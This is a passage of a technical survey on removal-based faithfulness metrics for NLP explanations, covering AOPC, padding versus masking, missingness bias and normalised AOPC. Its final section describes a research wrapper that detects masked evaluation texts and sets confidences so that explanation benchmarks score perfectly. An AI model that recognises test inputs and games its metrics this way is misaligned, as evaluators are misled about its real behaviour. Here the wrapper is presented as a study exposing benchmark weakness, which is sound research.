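| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. This favours ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, which amounts to leave-one-out. But if either a short history or heavy use were enough to trigger the whole penalty, as "great" or "superb" was enough for a positive verdict, correcting only one would change nothing. Both would then score zero under leave-one-out, while their Shapley shares would still be 2 each. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two approaches, because the rules require the principal reasons without specifying how to divide a joint effect.

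Their framework identifies the choices that a user of AOPC has to defend, and sometimes supplies a defence. It is less persuasive as evidence that everyone shares one underlying idea of faithfulness. Its conditions admit only criteria based on the model's outputs for original and altered inputs, so every criterion that fits treats faithfulness as a matter of outputs. De Cao and colleagues instead objected that, in the example of the 8s and 1s, the explanation preserved the output but left out digits that the model had counted. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, but none of their eight criteria does. Deleting words gives only indirect evidence about that computation.

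## Deleting, padding and masking words: how the replacement changes the score

How indirect the evidence from AOPC and log-odds scores is depends partly on what replaces the removed words. A neural network has no setting for "this word is absent", so a removal metric has to run the classifier on a changed text. Whoever computes the score decides whether to delete each removed word or replace it with a padding or mask token.

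### What the model receives

BERT and most later language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each one. It also records each token's position. Each layer then updates every token's numbers with information from the other tokens, a step called attention.

Take the sentence "The plot is not boring", which a classifier labels positive, and suppose an explanation ranks "not" highest.

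**Deletion** of "not" from "The plot is not boring" gives the classifier "The plot is boring". The sentence is shorter, "boring" moves up one place, and the result is ordinary English with the opposite meaning. Deletion doesn't always work this well. Deleting "boring" instead would leave "The plot is not", an incomplete sentence that rarely appears in reviews.

**A mask token** leaves a visible blank. BERT learned English largely by filling in such blanks. In its first stage of training, mask tokens replaced about 12% of the tokens, and BERT predicted the originals. But the second stage, which turns BERT into a sentiment classifier, normally uses complete texts, so it doesn't show which label a text with blanks should get. "Not", "very" and "so" would all fit the blank in the example.

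**An unknown-word token** stands for anything outside the model's vocabulary. Older models with whole-word vocabularies used it often. Most current models split rare words into smaller pieces instead, so the token rarely appears in their training data.

**A zero vector** replaces the word's embedding with zeros. BERT then adds numbers for the word's position and rescales the total, so its first layer still receives a non-zero input.

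**Blocking attention to a token** stops the other tokens from using it but leaves it in place, so the sentence keeps its length and "boring" stays in fifth place.

A **padding token** can amount to either of two quite different things, depending on a detail that papers often leave out.

### Padding and the attention mask

Graphics processors work fastest on many texts at once, arranged in a rectangular grid, so programs pad the shorter texts to fit. Padding should not affect the prediction, and in a transformer the attention mask is supposed to ensure that. The glossary of Hugging Face's software library, which many researchers use to run such models, says the mask marks the padded positions "so that the model does not attend to them" (quoted in *Clarification on the attention_mask*, a question on the Hugging Face user forum).

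The person asking had noticed that the code *adds* the mask to the attention scores, and wondered why it doesn't multiply. When a transformer updates one token, it computes a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j + m_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + m_k}}$$

The mask value $m_j$ is 0 for a visible position and a large negative number, such as −10,000, for a hidden one, which makes the hidden position's weight practically zero. Multiplying its score by zero instead would leave it some weight, because $e^0 = 1$.

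Suppose three positions have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the middle one holds padding. If the mask hides the padding, the attention weights are 88%, 0% and 12%. If it doesn't, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a quarter of the token's input comes from padding.

The padding embedding is close to arbitrary. The attention mask normally hides padding during training, so predictions don't depend on its embedding and training provides almost no signal for adjusting it. Hugging Face's version of BERT even sets the embedding lookup not to update the padding entry. The entry can still change, because BERT uses the same table to score candidate words when it fills in a blank, and padding is a candidate that is never correct. These updates don't train the model to handle padding in the middle of a film review.

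"Replaced with padding" can therefore describe two tests. If the program rebuilds the attention mask after inserting the padding, the result is the same as blocking attention to that position. If it reuses the original text's mask, the classifier processes a barely trained token as if it were a word. The same happens if the program supplies no mask, because Hugging Face's BERT then treats every position as text.

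In HEDGE, Chen and colleagues use padding both to build their explanations and to compute the log-odds score. To build the explanations, they need the model's average output when some words are known and the rest could be anything. They estimate this average with a single run in which padding replaces all the missing words, though the two would match only by chance. They mention the alternative of drawing many random substitutes from the dataset and averaging the outputs, but don't use it because it takes much more computation.

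Neither their account of the method nor the instructions in *HEDGE*, the code repository of the University of Virginia's language-processing group (UVa-NLP), mentions the attention mask. The instructions give the commands for running the code and list Hugging Face as the source of BERT. Someone repeating the experiment from these descriptions could build either test and call it the log-odds score.

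The older networks in such comparisons have no attention mask. Many of them process padding, but in training it usually appears at the end of short texts, so padding between two words is also unlike what they were trained on.

### Models with no padding or mask token

GPT-2 has neither a padding token nor a mask token. Its only special token marks the end of a document, and people usually reuse it for padding. This is harmless as long as the attention mask hides the token. If it is left visible in the middle of a sentence, it is worse than an untrained token, because the model has learned from its training data that the text before it belongs to a different document.

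Many newer models have the same problem. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked words in questions put to 50 open models. They replaced the words with the unknown-word token if a model had a suitable one, as Llama 2 and Mistral do, and with the padding token otherwise. In most of the Qwen models and all the OLMo 2 models, the padding token is also the end-of-text marker. In one Llama variant it also marks the end of a speaker's turn in a conversation, and in two sizes of Qwen3 it is a filler meant for images.

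Qin and colleagues write that the substitution cancels a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". That is hard to believe of an end-of-text marker in the middle of a question. It matters for their results, because they measure the joint effect of a set of words by inclusion and exclusion. In their example, "He is a green hand" (a green hand being a beginner), the basic form of the effect of "green" and "hand" together is

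$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\emptyset)$$

where $v$ is the model's output when it receives only the named words and the replacement token stands for all the others. The four runs replace three, four, four and five of the five words. The simplest effects thus come entirely from texts made up mostly of replacement tokens.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar text?

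Sara Hooker and colleagues made the best-known objection to these methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A model may perform worse on an altered input because the input has lost information, or because of distribution shift, meaning that the input is unlike anything the model was trained on. The score alone does not separate these two causes, so they retrained the model on altered inputs.

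Suppose replacing "sucks" with padding lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, while replacing "the" with padding lowers it to 0.80. "The" presumably carried no sentiment, so the second drop is probably a reaction to the padding itself, and so is some of the first. But subtracting the second drop (0.15) from the first (0.55) would not isolate the effect of removing "sucks", because the effect of padding can depend on the words that remain.

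Hase and colleagues reject the objection in this form because, in their view, the replacement clearly caused the given model's confidence to fall. A model trained on inputs with such replacements might have responded differently, but it would not be the model being explained.

The reply to Hooker is right about the cause, but the cause has two parts, because replacing "sucks" with padding removes one token and adds another. Running the same model once more with a different filler would show whether its confidence falls as far. If deletion lowers the probability by 0.20 and padding lowers it by 0.55, the model's dependence on the word doesn't fully explain either drop, so this part of Hooker's worry still stands.

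Hase and colleagues make what they consider a stronger argument. They borrow the term *socially misaligned* from Jacovi and Goldberg to describe an explanation that gives people a different kind of information from the kind they expect. Someone who reads that "sucks" was important expects to learn how training led the model to treat that word as evidence. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. It also depends heavily on what they call the model prior, roughly the tendencies that the designer's choices build in before the model sees any data. If these factors affect the score, it reflects something other than what readers wanted to know.

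Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words, trained on a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with the mask token. Every altered text is then a lone mask token, which was never among the training examples. The probability the model gives it becomes the baseline for every word in the dictionary.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the model is 98% sure that "awful" is negative and 98% sure that "superb" is positive, and that training runs with different seeds give three different outputs for an input containing only the mask token.

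| Probability of "negative" for a lone mask token | Drop for "awful" | Drop for "superb" | Mean drop | Mean log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.48 | −1.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.48 | −1.18 |

The three models give the same output for every word in the dictionary. Yet "awful" appears to matter eleven times as much as "superb" in the first model, and "superb" eleven times as much as "awful" in the last. The mean drop, which HEDGE calls AOPC, stays at 0.48, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The mean log ratio, which HEDGE calls log-odds, does change, but it looks better when the output for the mask token is lopsided, which has nothing to do with the quality of any explanation.

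The example is extreme because the replacement wipes out the whole text. When only one word of a twenty-word review is blanked out, nearly all of the classifier's input is still familiar, so the seed should matter less. The argument is therefore strongest against scores that remove a lot of the text, such as AOPC when it continues to the last word and sufficiency when it keeps only 5%. It also depends on what people expect from an explanation. Hase and colleagues assume a typical person who has heard the standard description, which seems reasonable but is not a finding.

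### How much the rule matters for text

Hase and colleagues tested which replacement rules produce the least familiar texts. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models, each with a different seed, on each of two tasks. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The researchers then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, and therefore the same information, so they took any difference in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the rule made the text.

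They compared deletion, the mask token, the zero vector, blocked attention and a method they call Marginalize, which averages the prediction over plausible substitutes from a language model. Blocked attention and the mask token did best. The better of those two beat the third-best rule by these margins at most:

| | SNLI | SST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

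With BERT on SST, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Deletion, which most AOPC scores for text use, was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa on SST. Marginalize was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement rule. Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or the mask token for models with ordinary training.

The result for Marginalize casts some doubt on accuracy as a measure. Its substitutes come from a language model, so its texts should look more natural than a row of blanks, but the substitutes also add content. If most of a hostile review is gone, a language model may well fill the gaps with praise, and a classifier that then answers "positive" is correct about the new text. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the altered text is strange or that it contains new evidence for the wrong label. The comparison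 between blocked attention and the zero vector is easier to interpret because neither adds any words.

The five rules did not include visible padding or the unknown-word token. They did in effect include hidden padding, as blocked attention, which did well. So a log-odds score might rest on one of the best rules in the experiment or on one that was not tested, depending on how the program set the attention mask.

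In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran every test three ways, by deleting words, blocking attention to them and replacing them with the mask token, and reported the average. Averaging keeps any one removal rule from deciding the outcome, but it also hides how much the results differed between rules. A reader would want to know that before trusting a small lead of one explanation method over another.

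For AOPC itself, there is a direct comparison of padding with deletion. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, come from the team that described the logic traps, and they computed every score both ways. They used BERT on SST and on MNLI, which sets the same task as SNLI with more varied texts. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points under padding and then under deletion:

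| Method | SST, top 10% | SST, top 20% | MNLI, top 10% | MNLI, top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 34.8 / 34.6 | 43.3 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 66.5 | 65.8 / 68.2 |
| L-Shapley | 31.9 / 38.8 | 41.0 / 45.6 | 62.1 / 69.2 | 67.4 / 71.8 |
| HEDGE | 34.3 / 34.0 | 46.7 / 44.1 | 68.2 / 68.3 | 70.9 / 70.9 |
| LIME | 39.3 / 40.3 | 56.6 / 55.8 | 73.4 / 76.6 | 79.3 / 78.9 |

HEDGE beats L-Shapley in all four columns under padding and loses to it in all four under deletion. The order of leave-one-out and L-Shapley also reverses in three of the four columns. A researcher who used only one of these replacement rules could therefore conclude that either HEDGE or L-Shapley is the better method, depending on the rule, and all four columns would support that conclusion.

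L-Shapley's scores rise by 4.4 to 7.1 points under deletion, while leave-one-out and HEDGE score about the same under deletion and padding. Ju and colleagues implemented leave-one-out with padding, and HEDGE uses padding too, so the similarity between a method and the test explains less than one might suspect.

LIME, however, stays ahead of the other three methods in every column under both rules, and no method in the table except L-Shapley shifts by more than 3.2 points. The choice between padding and deletion decides which method ranks higher when scores are close, as they often are in papers that introduce a new attribution method.

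With the top 20% of words deleted, LIME's AOPC for BERT on SST was 0.134 in the HEDGE paper but 0.558 in Ju and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of model, sentences from the same collection and the same rule. The other three methods' scores differ between the two papers by at most 0.044. Neither the formula nor the replacement can explain LIME's fourfold increase, so the most likely cause is a difference in how the two groups ran LIME. (Ju and colleagues generated 2,000 altered copies of each text.) The earlier conclusion that LIME is not fully capable of interpreting BERT probably reflects one implementation more than LIME itself.

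### Confident answers from leftovers

Deleting words can still produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, even though it adds no strange tokens. Shi Feng and colleagues showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The remaining words were often meaningless to a person. In their best-known example, a model answered questions about a passage, and they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave its original answer, with more confidence than it had on the full question.

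"Did" counts as an excellent explanation under sufficiency. The model's confidence may mean little here, because its training contained no one-word questions. Or the model may barely use the question and find a likely answer in the passage alone. This is plausible, since BERT kept 64% of its answers on the RACE reading test when every question was blanked out. In that case, "did" misleads only someone who assumes that the model uses the question. The rise in confidence favours the first explanation, since removing unused words should leave confidence about the same. But the sufficiency score is the same in both cases, so it cannot help to choose between them.

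### Missingness bias in images

The most thorough study of the problem concerns images, where nothing corresponds to deleting a word. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the altered images. Such networks need a complete rectangle of pixels, so a removed patch has to be filled with something.

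The network responded to the black squares themselves. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across the test set, predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the *least* relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original subject.

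They call this missingness bias, and it undermines the test that AOPC relies on. They compared four rankings of image patches: LIME explanations for the network itself, for a network of the same design trained with another seed, and for a different kind of network, plus a random ranking. Then they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, all four rankings did about equally well. The damage done by the black squares hid any effect of which patches were removed, so the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

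The bias also affects the explanations, since LIME works by removing patches too. Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations with eight different filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches agreed hardly more than random selections would.

A vision transformer did much better. It treats an image as a set of patches, each labeled with its position, so a program can leave some out without replacing them. With patches missing, the transformer still classified the flatworm correctly or, at worst, as a sea slug. In the removal test, the transformer's own explanations ranked first, those from a copy trained with a different seed ranked second, and random ones had little effect. The removal test can evidently tell good explanations from bad ones when the model can handle missing parts.

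Deleting a word is mechanically easy, but the sentence closes up around the gap, and Hase and colleagues' results show that this causes problems. Jain and colleagues assume that text is the easy case because "we can easily remove words from sentences". But leaving out a patch in a vision transformer is closer to blocking attention than to deleting a word, because the other patches keep their positions.

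### Measurements on newer language models

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias in text as well as in images. They compare how often the model picks each class on altered inputs with how often it picks each class on the originals:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{class frequencies, altered} \,\|\, \text{class frequencies, original})$$

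Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of frequencies differs from another. It is zero when they match. Words are removed at random, which should not favour any class.

A drift towards "healthy" might be a correct response to lost information, because a brain scan with the tumour blacked out should look healthy. Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, which makes this explanation less plausible. Multiple-choice questions avoid this ambiguity, because a damaged question gives no reason to prefer answer A to answer C.

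For text, they gave medical exam questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and replaced words with the string UNKWORDS. This is a separate replacement rule, since UNKWORDS is odd but ordinary text that somebody might have typed. The bias was 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, even after they fine-tuned the model on questions with about half the words replaced. A bias of 0.17 would result if a model that picked each of four answers equally often on the full questions picked one of them 52% of the time on the altered questions and split the rest evenly. The model still had a strong preference that the questions did not justify, even though the replacement was an ordinary string and the model had been trained to expect it.

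They also report that the bias is closely tied to the share of the input that is missing, as one would expect from Hase and colleagues' argument. The later steps of an AOPC curve, where most of the text is gone, therefore contain the most bias and are less trustworthy than the early ones, but a plain average weights all steps equally.

Researchers have fewer ways to replace words when they test the strongest current models. Most of these models are available only through an interface that accepts text, so outsiders can delete words or substitute other text, but they can't insert a zero vector or block an attention position. Sridhar and colleagues note that some of these interfaces also don't return the model's scores for its possible answers, and without those scores researchers can't measure a drop in confidence.

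## Experiments that change the model and compare scores

Researchers also use AOPC and similar scores to compare models. They apply one attribution method to two classifiers and call the classifier with the higher average score more interpretable. For example, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses LIME to explain sentiment predictions and deletes up to ten top-ranked words from each of 1,000 texts per dataset. AOPC was far lower for RoBERTa than for BERT, and Yoo and Qi took this as a sign that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT". Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models.

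Such a comparison makes sense only if the score depends on the explanation and not on other differences between the models. Researchers can test this by changing the model while keeping the attribution method and the metric the same.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replaced words with the unknown-word token, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the share replaced before the predicted label changed. A smaller share is a better score. With KernelSHAP explanations of IMDB film reviews, the share was 10% for BERT and 19% for RoBERTa, although the models had similar accuracy (92% and 95%). They also trained each model twice, changing only the random starting values of its final layers. The two versions agreed on the vast majority of predictions, but their explanations often differed. When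 integrated gradients was used to select the top quarter of words in SST sentences for each version of BERT, only 53% of the words selected for either version were selected for both.

Zafar and colleagues then randomised the final layers of trained models. Explanations of these "untrained" models still scored better than random rankings. The researchers present this as a warning about the metric, but it seems less alarming because a model with random final layers still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful explanation should find those words. Still, the result shows that an explanation can score well even when the model has learned nothing useful about the task.

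### Masking a film review

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) investigated why similar models get such different scores. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four datasets, ranked the words with integrated gradients, and replaced them with the unknown-word token until the label changed. Their score, fidelity, is 100% minus the average share of words replaced, so higher is better. A text whose label never changes counts as fully replaced, so it scores zero.

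One of their examples is an excerpt from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The table gives the classifier's confidence in "positive" as the words go, in ranked order:

| Words removed so far | Replaced with unknown-word token | Deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| and "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| and "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
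| and "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| and "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Masking the three top-ranked words lowers confidence to 71.7%, but masking two more raises it to 94.8%. The label stays positive throughout, so this text gets a fidelity of zero, even though the top three words look like sensible choices. Under the HEDGE paper's definition, AOPC would be 27.4 points with a cut-off of three words and 4.3 with a cut-off of five.

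The last row may explain why confidence recovers. The word "words" expresses no opinion, so 94.8% is probably close to what this classifier gives for any nearly empty text. If so, heavy masking would tend to change the labels of negative reviews but not positive ones, however good the explanations were. One excerpt can't establish this, but Crothers and colleagues note more generally that a classifier may not treat its two labels symmetrically when most of the text is missing.

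### Toxic comments

The biggest difference between the two models was on comments from Wikipedia, which the classifiers had to label as toxic or not:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1 (accuracy, with both labels counting equally) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose label never changed | 9% | 86% |

RoBERTa's score is low because the labels of 86% of the comments never changed, as the last row of the table shows, and each of those comments contributes zero to the average. The other 14% must have an average fidelity of about 84, which means their labels changed after only 16% of the words were removed. The comments whose labels changed under BERT average about 33, so about two-thirds of their words had to be removed. The scores would usually be read as showing that BERT is almost three times as interpretable, but they are little evidence of that.

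Most of those labels should not have changed. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are not toxic, and removing words from a polite comment is very unlikely to turn it into an insult. If the tested comments had a similar mix, BERT must have switched from "not toxic" to "toxic" on most of them as unknown-word tokens replaced more of the words, and its higher score would come largely from these mistakes.

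The gap between BERT and RoBERTa also varies by dataset. On SST sentences, the two had similar fidelity (49.1 for BERT and 45.5 for RoBERTa), and on tweets about climate change RoBERTa scored higher, 72.2 to 67.8. These results count against Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa is less interpretable in general, though Crothers and colleagues measured label changes, not AOPC. They argue that their criticism also applies to AOPC because it averages the model's confidence on the same kind of masked text, and that confidence also varies between models.

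### How far masking moves a text

Crothers and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar masked texts are to each model. They averaged the lists of numbers that a model's second-to-last layer produces for a text's tokens, which gave one embedding for the whole text. Then they tracked the average embedding of each dataset as they masked more words.

As more tokens were masked, the text's embedding moved away from its starting point in every dataset. The numbers within each embedding also became more uniform, as one might expect when a single token fills more of the text. SST sentences in the sample have about 12 tokens, and masking two clearly separated them from the originals on a two-dimensional map. Masking two tokens had little effect on the Wikipedia comments, which average 97 tokens, but those comments usually need far more masking before the label changes.

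For the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's embeddings moved less than BERT's, and Crothers and colleagues suggest this may be why RoBERTa's labels changed so rarely. That explanation seems incomplete given the results for the climate tweets. With half the average number of tokens masked, RoBERTa's average embedding again moved less than BERT's (0.34 against 0.46), yet RoBERTa had the higher fidelity. Some of the movement is also automatic, because replacing half the tokens with the same token changes the average. The masked texts are clearly unfamiliar, but we don't know how many of the label changes this explains.

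### Low sensitivity and robustness to attack

An adversarial attack is a small change to a text that makes a classifier change its label when a person would not. In one of Crothers and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a news story about a "recall vote" in Venezuela as world news. An attack replaces "vote" with "election", and the label becomes business news. Replacing "vote" with the unknown-word token has the same effect.

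The explanation scores high on a removal metric for that second change, because it ranked "vote" highly and removing the word changed the label at once. Someone worried about attacks would consider the change a defect. A model that still classified the story correctly without "vote" would be more robust but would score lower. Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. Whether high sensitivity is good depends on the task. Removing the only insult from a toxic comment should change the label, but masking one word of a news story usually should not.

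The name is good because it describes the measurement without implying that a higher number is better. However, their experiments make it hard to equate low sensitivity with robustness. Yoo and Qi had found that adversarial training, in which a model also learns from attacked texts, raised AOPC. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models this way, using four kinds of attack, and tested them on ordinary texts. All 16 models for the two toxicity datasets became more sensitive to masking. The largest change was in a RoBERTa model, whose fidelity rose from 5.0 to 86.9. The other 16 models, for film reviews and climate tweets, changed by at most 3.7 points.

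Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on these scores, and they advise against using the scores to compare the interpretability of different models. If low sensitivity were simply robustness, adversarial training should have reduced sensitivity. However, the attacks used altered spellings and substitute words, so resistance to them may not carry over to unknown-word tokens.

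### Correct explanations with different scores

The experiments so far cannot rule out that integrated gradients or KernelSHAP simply explains one model better than another. Edin and colleagues avoid this problem with invented models whose correct attributions are known:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed. With all four present, both models output 1.0, and the weights are the correct attributions. Removing features from most to least important gives these drops:

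| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $f_1$ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The average is AOPC over all four steps, which Edin and colleagues call comprehensiveness. Both explanations are perfect, but the explanation of $f_2$ scores higher because $f_2$ gets most of its output from one feature. $f_2$ also does better on sufficiency, which reverses the order of removal and should be low, with 0.35 against 0.50. None of the inputs here are unfamiliar, because a linear model handles a zero like any other value.

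Scores based on label changes have the same weakness, as Edin and colleagues suspected. Suppose the label changes when the output falls below 0.5. This takes two removals for $f_1$ and one for $f_2$. Crothers and colleagues' formula then gives the perfect explanations a fidelity of 50% for $f_1$ and 75% for $f_2$.

Interactions between features can change the possible scores even more. In Edin and colleagues' other two models, $f_3$ and $f_4$, the features form two pairs. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ adds 0.7 to the output, and the pair $x_3$ and $x_4$ adds 0.3.

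In $f_3$, either feature of a pair is enough to add the full amount, like "great" and "superb" in the earlier example. Removing $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is also removed, so the best ranking produces drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.60. In $f_4$, a pair counts only when both features are present. Removing $x_1$ causes a drop of 0.7 and removing $x_3$ causes the remaining 0.3, so the best ranking produces an average drop of 0.925.

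The average drop also has a lower limit. For $f_3$, the lowest average comes from removing one feature from each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair, which gives drops of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0. For $f_4$, it comes from removing the weaker pair first, which gives drops of 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
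| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible ranking for $f_3$, so comparing the two raw scores would make the worse explanation look better.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. Edin and colleagues searched every possible word order for 339 Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

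### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to report where a score falls between the lowest and highest possible for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

This is the formula in the last line of their algorithm. The equation in the paper's main text subtracts the highest value in the numerator, presumably by mistake, since that would make every score zero or negative. With the correct formula, the perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1. An AOPC of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for $f_1$, 0.45 for $f_2$ and 1 for $f_3$.

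The exact version finds the limits by trying every order of the words. A text of $N$ words has $N!$ orders, or about 479 million for 12 words, so this works only for short texts. The faster version runs a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, once to find the highest AOPC and once to find the lowest.

Edin and colleagues choose the beam size (the number of partial orders the search keeps at each step) by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, and on short texts it gave nearly the same rankings as the exact search. A review of 100 tokens took about a minute with BERT on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The fifth dataset, a collection of news articles called AG-News, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that its classifiers respond to combinations of words that a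 narrow search misses, but they did not test this.

They then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
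| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changes the order of the models much more than the order of the attribution methods. The effect on models is strongest for comprehensiveness on AG-News, where a rank correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. It is weak for comprehensiveness on the three review datasets, and for sufficiency on SNLI the order of the models did not change. An old comparison of raw scores may therefore still be right, but confirming it requires computing the limits.

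Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for its RoBERTa counterpart. Every other method also did worse on that RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that this model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions. Yoo and Qi's observation may therefore be partly right for some models. If so, it would describe how well current methods rank words for those models, and a better method might close the gap.

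### What normalisation does not repair

The limits used for normalisation are computed from altered texts, just as the score is. If a classifier reacts to the mask tokens themselves, the search for the highest AOPC will find the masking orders that provoke the strongest reaction, and a normalised score of 1 will mean that an explanation's order provokes it as strongly as possible. Normalisation puts two models' scores on the same scale, but it does not make either model's response to masked text more meaningful.

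GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text marker. On SNLI, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were about the same, so removing the highest-ranked words first made little more difference than removing the lowest-ranked first. Edin and colleagues suspect that the marker disrupts the model wherever it appears.

Normalisation also causes a problem when the two limits are close together. Take a linear model with weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The order of removal hardly matters, so its AOPC always lies between 0.6175 and 0.6325. Normalisation still gives the best ranking 1 and the worst 0, although the model relies on its features almost equally. If all the weights were 0.25, the formula would divide zero by zero.

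Normalized AOPC still measures only how well an explanation orders the features. For $f_2$, attributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 get the same perfect score as attributions of 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.19, because both sets rank the features in the same order. The second set would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much the model depends on its top feature.

### A model that recognises masked text

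Edin and colleagues' models score differently because they combine features differently. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper around an existing classifier to show that scores can also differ between models that treat ordinary texts almost identically.

The wrapper contains a second BERT model, the case detector, which learns to recognise the texts that comprehensiveness and sufficiency use. For every training text, Hsia and colleagues made one version with only the highlighted words (the top 10%) and one with everything except those words. For a classifier with two labels, the detector has five cases to tell apart: an original text, and each of the two altered versions for each label. The wrapper then does the following:

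- If the text is an original, it returns the classifier's usual output.
- If the text contains only the words highlighted for a label, it sets the confidence in that label to 100%.
- If those words are missing, it sets the confidence in that label to 0%.

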